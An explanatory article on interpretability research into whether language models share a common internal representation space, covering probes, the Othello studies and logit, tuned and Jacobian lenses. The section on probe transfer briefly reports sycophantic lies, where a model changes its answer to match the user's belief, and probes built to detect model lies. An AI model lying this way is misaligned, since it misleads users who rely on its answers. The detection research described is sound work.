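# Evidence for a Shared Internal Representation Space in a Neural Network

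## What would count as a shared representation space

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, until the outputs are good. Because nobody designs the resulting computation by hand, researchers have to work backwards to learn how it produces those outputs. Some patterns in the numbers computed between input and output carry recognisable information, such as the language of a text or the intermediate result of a sum. Such a pattern is called a *representation*.

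A network might keep its representations in one common format that many of its parts can use, or in many private formats that each serve one narrow job. With a common format, researchers could use a single method to read much of what the network is computing, but they would need a separate method for each private format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models by Gurnee and colleagues, presents the fullest case so far for a common format.

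### How a transformer holds information

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one list of numbers for each token position. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still like because it is easy to analyze, keeps 768 numbers per position and revises them in twelve successive layers. An *activation* is the list at one layer and one position while the network processes an input.

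Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, each of which picks out positions in the text so far and copies information from them to the current one. The *MLP block* (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each position separately, passing its numbers through a large set of neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a simplified layer in two lines:

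U = H + attention(H)

H′ = U + MLP(U)

Here H is the layer's input and H′ is its output. The plus signs matter because they show that the heads and the MLP block add updates to what they receive instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. A component "reads" from the stream by taking an input from it through a linear map, and "writes" to the stream by adding an output to it through another linear map. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

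A list of 768 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, and much research on the insides of networks assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption precisely. If concepts with directions W₁, W₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. A later component can detect a concept by measuring how far the activation extends along that concept's direction. The assumption seems to hold often but not always. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

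### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely represents more concepts than that. A network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is called *superposition*. It causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up something of every overlapping concept that is present.

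*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three concepts are represented by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. When two are present at strength 1, each reads as ½. When all three are present equally, they cancel, the activation is zero, and no method can distinguish this state from one with no concepts present. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks adopt similar arrangements when concepts are rare enough, though they thought it very unclear how far the result applies to real models.

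Superposition complicates every test of a shared space. Editing an activation along one concept direction slightly changes the readings along others. Because there are more directions than dimensions, there are also usually many ways to break up the same activation into concepts.

### Why the architecture leaves the question open

Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, but this doesn't guarantee a shared representation space. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compares the stream to a wide radio band on which each component transmits and receives at its own frequencies. Each head in GPT-2 small works with only 64 dimensions' worth of the stream's 768, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that heads can easily write to completely separate subspaces and never interact. The stream's coordinates also have no meaning of their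 own, since rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A direction stands for "France" only because some weights write along it when France comes up and other weights respond to it.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found a nearly private code of this kind in GPT-2 small, which affects the model's output but is used by only a handful of heads. They studied sentences in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, where the model should continue with "Mary". A "mover" head in a late layer copies a name from earlier in the text, and a few "inhibition" heads before it steer it away from the repeated name. The researchers split each inhibition head's weights into 64 components, each of which can write along only one line, and found that the signal to the mover head ran mostly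 through one or two of them. They then replaced a head's output with a point on that line. Moving the point in one direction steered the mover head away from the first name, and moving it in the other direction steered it away from the second, whatever the names were.

GPT-2 small also contains something closer to broadcasting, because the heads in its first two layers mostly write in directions that many later heads read. Wang scored every pair of an earlier and a later head by how well the directions that one writes line up with the directions that the other reads, and compared the scores with what random orientations would give. For one of the three channels by which heads can influence each other, 55% of the pairs lined up much better than chance and 34% much worse. For the channel that carries the content a later head copies, 65% lined up much worse than chance. Freshly initialised models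 show almost none of this pattern, so training produces both the good and the poor alignment. These scores come from the weights alone, so they show which channels exist but not how much passes through them on a given text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly compares the heads of a single layer and finds only very weak effects, with heads tending to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones.

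Some newer designs use hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with several parallel streams and learn how much to mix them. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), networks with two specialised streams barely mixed them in the top layers. On average, each stream kept a weight of about 0.99 on its own content, compared with 0.72 in a comparison network without the specialisation. A network acquires one format or several during training, so finding out which requires examining the trained network.

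### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a privileged, widely shared format comes from the study of the brain. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed what is now called global workspace theory. Dehaene (2026) summarises the model in lecture slides for the Collège de France. In the model, many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or for spatial orientation, operate in parallel. At any moment a single coalition of them sends its outputs to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts the information to all the other processors.

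Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed a neural version of the workspace and gathered evidence that much processing happens outside it. In one set of experiments, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before each number appeared, the experimenters flashed another one, masked so that people did not consciously see it. The hidden number still sped up the response, more so the closer it was to the visible one, and brain measurements showed that it had begun to activate the motor cortex. Information can thus travel from perception to the preparation of a movement without becoming generally available.

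The philosopher Ned Block defined general availability as access consciousness in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). A state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is "poised for use as a premise in reasoning" and for the rational control of action and speech. Block holds that the three conditions are together sufficient but not all necessary. He gives speech the least weight because chimpanzees presumably have such states without it, although speech is often the best practical guide. He contrasts access consciousness with blindsight, in which some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well when pressed to say whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted. Access in this sense is defined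 by what a representation does in a system, and finding it in a network does not settle whether the network experiences anything.

There is also an engineering reason to expect a common format. If ten parts of a network produce results that ten others need, they could require a separate code for each of the hundred pairs, whereas with a common code each of the twenty parts has to learn only one. Gurnee and colleagues make this argument about intermediate results that the network writes once and many processes read. They also say it is not obvious that a language model would have developed such a format, since the brain's workspace depends on recurrent loops that a transformer lacks. The usefulness of a common format is a reason to look for one, but it is fairly weak evidence that one exists.

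### Three requirements and their rivals

Turned into something testable, the idea makes three demands.

*Coherence* means that the same content has the same code wherever it arises, and that contents represented together are consistent with one another. The direction for France in a question about capitals should also be the direction for France in a recipe. A network that represents "spider" while working out a number of legs should arrive at "eight". Codes may change from layer to layer, so the definition has to allow some translation between layers, but fitting a separate translation for each concept would make the requirement trivial to meet. The rival explanation is that the network has a collection of unrelated directions. It could have one direction for France in geography and another for France in cooking, and they would seem unified only because a researcher labeled both of them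 "France".

*Causal efficacy* means that changing the content of a representation changes behaviour in the way the content predicts. The change has to match the prediction because almost any large disturbance to an activation will change the output, usually for the worse. If someone replaces France with Japan inside the network and the answer to "What is the capital?" goes from Paris to Tokyo, that is far more informative than an answer that turns to gibberish. The alternative explanation is that the information is a by-product of how the network computed something else, and nothing downstream uses it.

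*Accessibility* means that many different parts of the network, including those that produce reports, can use the same representation. The alternative is a private channel between two circuits, and the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small comes close to being one. Merullo and colleagues find that the inhibition mechanism serves many tasks in which the model retrieves something from its context. But a single small circuit can be useful in many tasks, so success across tasks does not by itself show that many parts of the network use the representation.

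The demands are largely independent, as a few invented cases make clear. Suppose a network answers questions about countries.

- Whenever a text is in French, the network writes along a certain direction, always the same one, and never in contradiction with anything else it holds. No later weights read that direction. A researcher will find it every time, and erasing it will change nothing. The representation is coherent and does no work.
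- One circuit looks up capitals and another looks up currencies. A push along a certain direction means "France" to the first and "Japan" to the second. Within either kind of question, editing the direction changes the answer exactly as predicted. The representation has causal efficacy, but there is no common code, and each message has a single reader.
- Dozens of heads can read a direction that marks France in news stories and cheese in recipes. On every question in the test set, a second copy of the information reaches the output by another route, so edits to the direction have no visible effect. The direction is accessible but not coherent, and it fails the causal test.

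The last case, accessibility without causal efficacy, is less clear-cut than the others. If many parts of the network can use a representation, changing it should make a difference in some situation, so finding no effect may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right task. Accessibility, like Block's "poised", concerns what parts of the network are in a position to do, and a finite set of tests can miss that.

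### From decodable to one space

Researchers' claims about representations range from weak to strong, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for the next stronger one.

The weakest claim is that a content is *decodable*, meaning that someone with access to the activations can work out what it is. Whether they succeed depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active concepts that share a single dimension, where one raises its value and the other lowers it. The best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each concept, however rare they are, while a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers nearly all of it. A failed attempt to decode a content is therefore weak evidence that the content is absent.

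A stronger claim is that the network *uses* the content, and showing this requires an intervention. Shi and colleagues put several steps between the weaker claim and this one, on a six-step scale that runs from statistical presence to an account that predicts new results it was not fitted to. (They use "accessibility" to mean that a given type of decoder can recover the content, regardless of how many parts of the network can use it.) Their scale deals with one feature at a time, so it does not cover the next claim, that *many parts* of the network use the same representation. To support that claim, researchers have to identify the parts that read the representation and show that they all respond to the same code.

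The strongest claim is that the widely used representations form *one space*. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream of them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited as a commentary on the Claude study. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, while the two groups have little influence on each other and reach the output by different routes. Each representation would still pass every test that examines one representation at a time. To show that they belong together, one would want evidence about how they relate, such as evidence that they compete for limited room, that those already present influence which enter next, or that shared machinery carries all of them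 and little else.

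## What a trained probe shows

Researchers usually show that a property can be decoded from a network's activations by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts the property from those activations. Suppose they want to know whether a network represents the tense of a sentence's main verb. They run many sentences through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and record the activation at one layer and one position for each sentence. They label each activation "past" or "present", fit a classifier to most of them, and measure how often it labels the rest correctly. They usually repeat this at every layer.

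A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the verb is in the past tense. Writing the labels as y = +1 and y = −1, training chooses the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b))), usually with a penalty that keeps w small. The fitted w is a candidate for the concept direction.

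A simpler recipe is the difference of means:

w = (average h over past-tense sentences) − (average h over present-tense sentences)

This direction picks up anything that differs on average between the two groups, so the examples need to vary in every other respect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for unspoken intermediate concepts, such as China, in much this way. They averaged activations over prompts that hint at China through different clues and ask different things about it, and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. (They then split each direction into two components to see which one drives the answer.)

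A nonlinear probe puts a layer of neurons between the activation and the prediction. It can detect properties that depend on combinations of directions, but it can also do more of the computing itself.

### When the probe does the work

If an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn to predict any property of that input. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed.

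Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with that task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They called the gap between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

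| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost anything. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on its first but 5.4 points more selective, possibly because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

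Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a pure memoriser performs best on them, and that they don't resemble language, since in such a task a word like "love" could never be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which is to measure how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations.

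Researchers still use random labels, but now tailor them to the specific shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

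The input can also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests reading every score against a floor, which is what some simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies, a task that requires inferring how much the studies truly differ. On a new kind of data, a probe's score (the fraction of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, not because the representation had broken down. The highest score the data allowed fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the share of the available information that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Garg also reanalysed four influential probing studies of language models, comparing their results with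 a floor computed from the input text. Some of their claims held up, while the text alone largely explained others.

### Information that the task does not need

Even a perfectly selective probe can find a property that the network never uses. To show this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In one version of the training data every sentence was in the past tense, so representing tense could not help. They then probed the encoders for tense on new sentences in both tenses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one recurrent encoder the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the encoder had been trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Across encoders, probes decoded tense, subject number and object number with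 72% to 83% accuracy even when the property had been useless in training.

Much of this information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to roughly 60%, which was still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In another experiment, encoders had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Detection was less accurate in smaller encoders.

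None of these encoders was a transformer, but one clear case of a decodable property being irrelevant is enough to show that a probe's accuracy cannot establish that a network relies on what the probe finds.

### The Othello board

The best-known attempt to show that a network uses the information a probe decodes involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and discs trapped in a line between two of the opponent's change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's only input was the list of squares played, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. When the training data excluded all games that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the error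 rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained copy of the network. The error rate of nonlinear probes was as low as 1.7%, against about 26% on the untrained copy. The team concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

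That conclusion depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with the original labels. The network predicts moves for both sides, so its direction for "mine" indicates black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every turn, which a single weighted sum cannot do, but a nonlinear probe can combine the reading with whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the linear representation, even in a network with one layer. So a linear probe may fail only because the researchers tested for the wrong property, and a nonlinear probe may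 succeed by computing that property from a simpler representation.

Both teams also edited the board inside the network. Li and colleagues adjusted the activation at the latest move until their probe's output showed one changed square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case, counting both missed and wrongly included moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding a probe direction to the residual stream at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the predicted moves changed to match the new board.

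The edits had to cover several layers to work well, because after a single edit the next layer could partly restore the original board from information the edit had not touched. The network also probably uses more than the board to predict moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these endgames, so the network was using the board representation there too.

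Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, point out that probes do not reveal how information is arranged across a whole network. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, addressed part of this by training single networks on two games at once. One pair was standard Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour and different moves are legal. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the standard game's directions still steered play in the variant almost as well as adding the variant's own. The network seems to have used much of the same representation of the board for both games.

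Another variant kept the rules but scrambled which token stood for which square. The similarity was 0.03, no better than chance. After the best rotation it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. A single rotation of the residual stream, applied at almost any layer, also turned activations from the standard game into ones that produced correct moves in the scrambled game. The network had learned the same structure twice but represented it along different directions. A component tuned to the "mine" direction in one game would detect almost nothing in the other, so the two representations are not coherent in the sense used here, although they would count as equivalent under a comparison that allows rotations.

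### Whether probes carry over to new data

If a representation is coherent, a probe trained on one kind of text should work on another. Truth is the most contested case. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between datasets of general factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those datasets and ones on biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and a probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh.

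Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found more sharing. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. They did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match what the user believes. Yet a single probe trained on all the data worked well on every kind. Ying and colleagues infer that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe can fail on new data because it found a specific one. They also showed that ordinary cosine similarity predicts transfer poorly, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which activations vary predicts it almost perfectly. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' geometric argument, but not their evidence that probes failed to transfer.

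A probe can fit several domains by adding together a separate direction for each, so the success of joint training is not strong evidence for a common code. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, and their steering experiment on a smaller Llama model is consistent with it. Steering along most domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction reduced it. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts.

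Successful transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained to detect lies in one of three domains (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two, but acknowledges that the probe may have detected a shared surface structure. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found that deception probes rely heavily on surface features of their training data. Restricting the probes to a few well-chosen directions brought their performance on new datasets close to that of probes trained on those datasets. Other kinds of probe also perform worse on unfamiliar data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency lost 38% of their performance on new collections of text, and *Building Production-Ready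 Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports difficulties with long inputs and extended conversations.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the text helps to separate these explanations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made this comparison for probes that detect unsafe requests, on a test set whose safe requests deliberately contain alarming words. The probes' AUC, the chance of ranking a random unsafe request above a random safe one, was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. The probes also kept working after further training had rotated the relevant direction by 17 to 35 degrees, so moderately different directions can classify the same examples almost equally well.

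### Probes and the three requirements

Probes are most useful for testing whether a network's representations are consistent across contexts and with one another. Researchers can train a probe in one context, test it in others with different wording, and check that it beats a classifier that sees only the text. They can also decode several things at once, such as the squares of an Othello board, and check whether the results fit together. A good score from a probe trained on every context at once does not prove that the contexts share a code, because the probe may have learned a separate code for each.

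A trained probe gives researchers a direction in the network's activations that they can edit, or remove to see which abilities get worse. The probe's score is not evidence that this direction affects the network's output. If editing the direction changes nothing, the network may still use the information the probe detects, because the direction that best separates two sets of examples may not be the one that later layers respond to.

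Accessibility is even harder to establish, because researchers attach the probe from outside the network. The probe takes the whole activation as input, while each attention head reads only a small part of it. If a probe succeeds at many layers and positions, the content is there for other components to read, but only the weights or an intervention can show which components read it. Even the Othello edits don't show this, because they measure only one behaviour, the choice of the next move.

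## Reading activations through the model's own vocabulary

A *lens* uses the model's own output matrix to turn an activation from the middle of the network into a ranked list of tokens. Each layer has one fixed map, which is used for every prompt and requires no labeled examples. Researchers also don't have to guess in advance what the network might represent, as they do with a probe, which detects only the property it was trained to detect.

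### The logit lens and its assumption

Researchers call a transformer's final matrix, which scores every token, the *unembedding matrix* (W_U). A normalisation step rescales the residual stream just before it, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same steps to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

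This amounts to deleting everything the remaining layers would have added. It makes sense only if all layers use the same coordinates, so that the direction for "Mars" halfway through the network is also the direction for "Mars" at the end. There is some reason to expect this, because whatever a layer writes to the stream persists unless later layers change it, but a network doesn't have to keep its coordinates fixed.

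Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the assumption holds much better in some models than in others. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. The lens also favours some tokens whatever the text. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over tokens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

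### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed learning a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Here A is a square matrix and b is a constant vector. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A and b until the lens's output matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts that output much better than the logit lens, and with far less bias. The directions that most influence the lens also tend to have an unusually large influence on the model.

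The training target is also the method's weakness, because training a lens to predict the final output doesn't reward it for showing the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appears only lower down the list, if at all. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens picks up early signs of what kind of token is coming and then reports the most likely token of that kind. They also found that in the first third of the network, the matrix A has almost no effect, and the lens's whole advantage over the logit lens comes from b, which is the same for every input.

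### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from what would happen to the output if the activation were slightly different. Let h be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let z be the final residual stream at position t′, which is either t or some later position. (Earlier positions don't matter, since information in these models only flows forward through the text.) If someone adds a small vector δ to h, then

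change in z ≈ (∂z/∂h) δ

The matrix ∂z/∂h is called the *Jacobian*. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of z changes as coordinate j of h increases. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt and from position to position, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

J_ℓ = average of ∂z/∂h over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

They used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the lens puts it in place of all the layers that follow:

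J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged.

For each prompt, one backward pass per coordinate of z gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the published code sums over the later positions and averages over everything else. When prompts have equal length, the result is the average over all pairs of positions times a constant, which the normalisation removes. For Sonnet 4.5, the team took z from the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier.

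A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation, which treats the effect as proportional to the change, however large. The derivation doesn't justify this step, so experiments have to show whether it works.

### What the averaging does

Suppose an activation represents France. In a prompt that asks for a capital, strengthening the representation makes "Paris" more likely. In a prompt about money it makes "euro" more likely, and in one about cheese, "Brie". A Jacobian from any one of these prompts reflects both what the activation represents and how the model uses it in that prompt. When Jacobians are averaged over a thousand varied prompts, each particular use is rare and adds little to the result. The average should still capture the activation's tendency to make the word "France" more likely, now or at some later point.

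The J-lens therefore lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to say in general, which may not be the words it is about to say. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

Pairs of positions contribute less evenly to the average than the formula suggests. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position in a prompt affects each later one in Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that a small minority of pairs dominates. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its close neighbours, while others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs made it show intermediate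 concepts better. Across six tasks, a concept that the model needed appeared in the lens's top ten at 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. Most pairs in the ordinary average thus seem to contribute noise.

### Why a Jacobian is not a regression

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but they behave quite differently. The tuned lens is fitted by regression, so it captures what the final layer usually contains when the activation has a certain content. If activations that represent Mars are usually followed by "red" in the output, the regression will link Mars to "red", even though a later layer still has to compute "red" from Mars.

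A Jacobian measures what would change if the activation represented Mars very slightly more strongly and everything else stayed the same. A change this small does not activate new neurons or start a new chain of associations. The Jacobian therefore mostly reflects the content already in the activation, and little of what the model would later compute from it.

Yan and colleagues show that this contrast does not always hold. They prove that if activations are Gaussian, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear regression, however nonlinear the later layers are. Their proof treats the later output as a function of a single activation. In a real model, the output also depends on the rest of the prompt and activations are not Gaussian, so the two maps can differ, and the size of the difference has to be measured for each model. The tuned lens is also trained to predict only the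 next token, while the J-lens covers later tokens too.

### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives a matrix with one row per token. Each row is a *J-lens vector*, the direction the lens assigns to that token at layer ℓ. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation. Researchers can therefore use a single vector as a probe for one token, or add it to an activation and observe the effect.

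A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors are *overcomplete*, meaning there are more of them than are needed to span the space. If any number of them could be combined, they could typically reproduce any activation in infinitely many ways. But Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few are strongly active at a time. They define the *J-space* at a layer as the set of all linear combinations of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. They call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary and usually keep it to 25 or less, roughly the number of vectors they found to be meaningfully active at once.

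Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and every multiple of each point, including negative ones. A small example shows how the J-space fails on both counts. Take a stream with two dimensions and three tokens, whose J-lens vectors are

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (1, 1)

If k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one along each vector. The points 2a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1) are both in it, but their sum (2, 1) is not, and neither is −a = (−1, 0).

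If an activation lies outside the J-space, its *J-space component* is the nearest point inside. For (2, 1), the nearest points on the three rays are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), at distances of 1, 2 and about 0.71. The J-space component is therefore (1.5, 1.5), and the remainder, (0.5, −0.5), is the *non-J-space component*.

If k = 2, the J-space grows to the whole quarter of the plane in which both coordinates are zero or positive. It now includes (2, 1), which can be written as either 2a + b or a + c. A researcher could therefore correctly report either that the activation contains the first and second tokens or that it contains the first and third. (The point also equals 2c − b, but negative coefficients aren't allowed.) The point −a is still outside.

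In this example, two vectors cover a quarter of the space. In a real model, each set of 25 vectors covers a cone of only 25 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds or thousands, so most activations are far from all of the cones. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of Sonnet 4.5's activations at any layer. Algorithms for finding this component look for a good combination, not necessarily the best one, because checking every set of 25 tokens would take far too long.

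The name "J-space" has caused some confusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, uses it for the range of layers in which the J-lens works best. In the original definition, each layer has its own J-space, whether or not its contents are of interest.

### How the three lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next token. The sets cover two-step factual questions, opposites in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, passages that evoke an unnamed idea, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. The team checked how high each lens ranked the hidden concept at its best layer.

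The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on factual questions and evoked ideas and by a substantial one on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on couplets and evoked ideas it found almost nothing. In those two sets the researchers read the lens at a line break or a full stop, where the next token carries little information, so a lens that tracks the next token reveals little.

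A lens might list the right word even if its direction for that word is not the one the model uses. To test this, the team removed each lens's direction for the hidden concept from the activations and measured how much the model's output changed. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer as intended substantially more often with J-lens directions than with the others.

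The ranking reverses when the lenses are scored on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since they did not build the lens to predict the output, but it means that which lens does best depends on the test. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. That test scored next-token prediction, where the original study also found the J-lens weakest, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens after the next one, which is harder to discount. The post did not test for hidden intermediate concepts.

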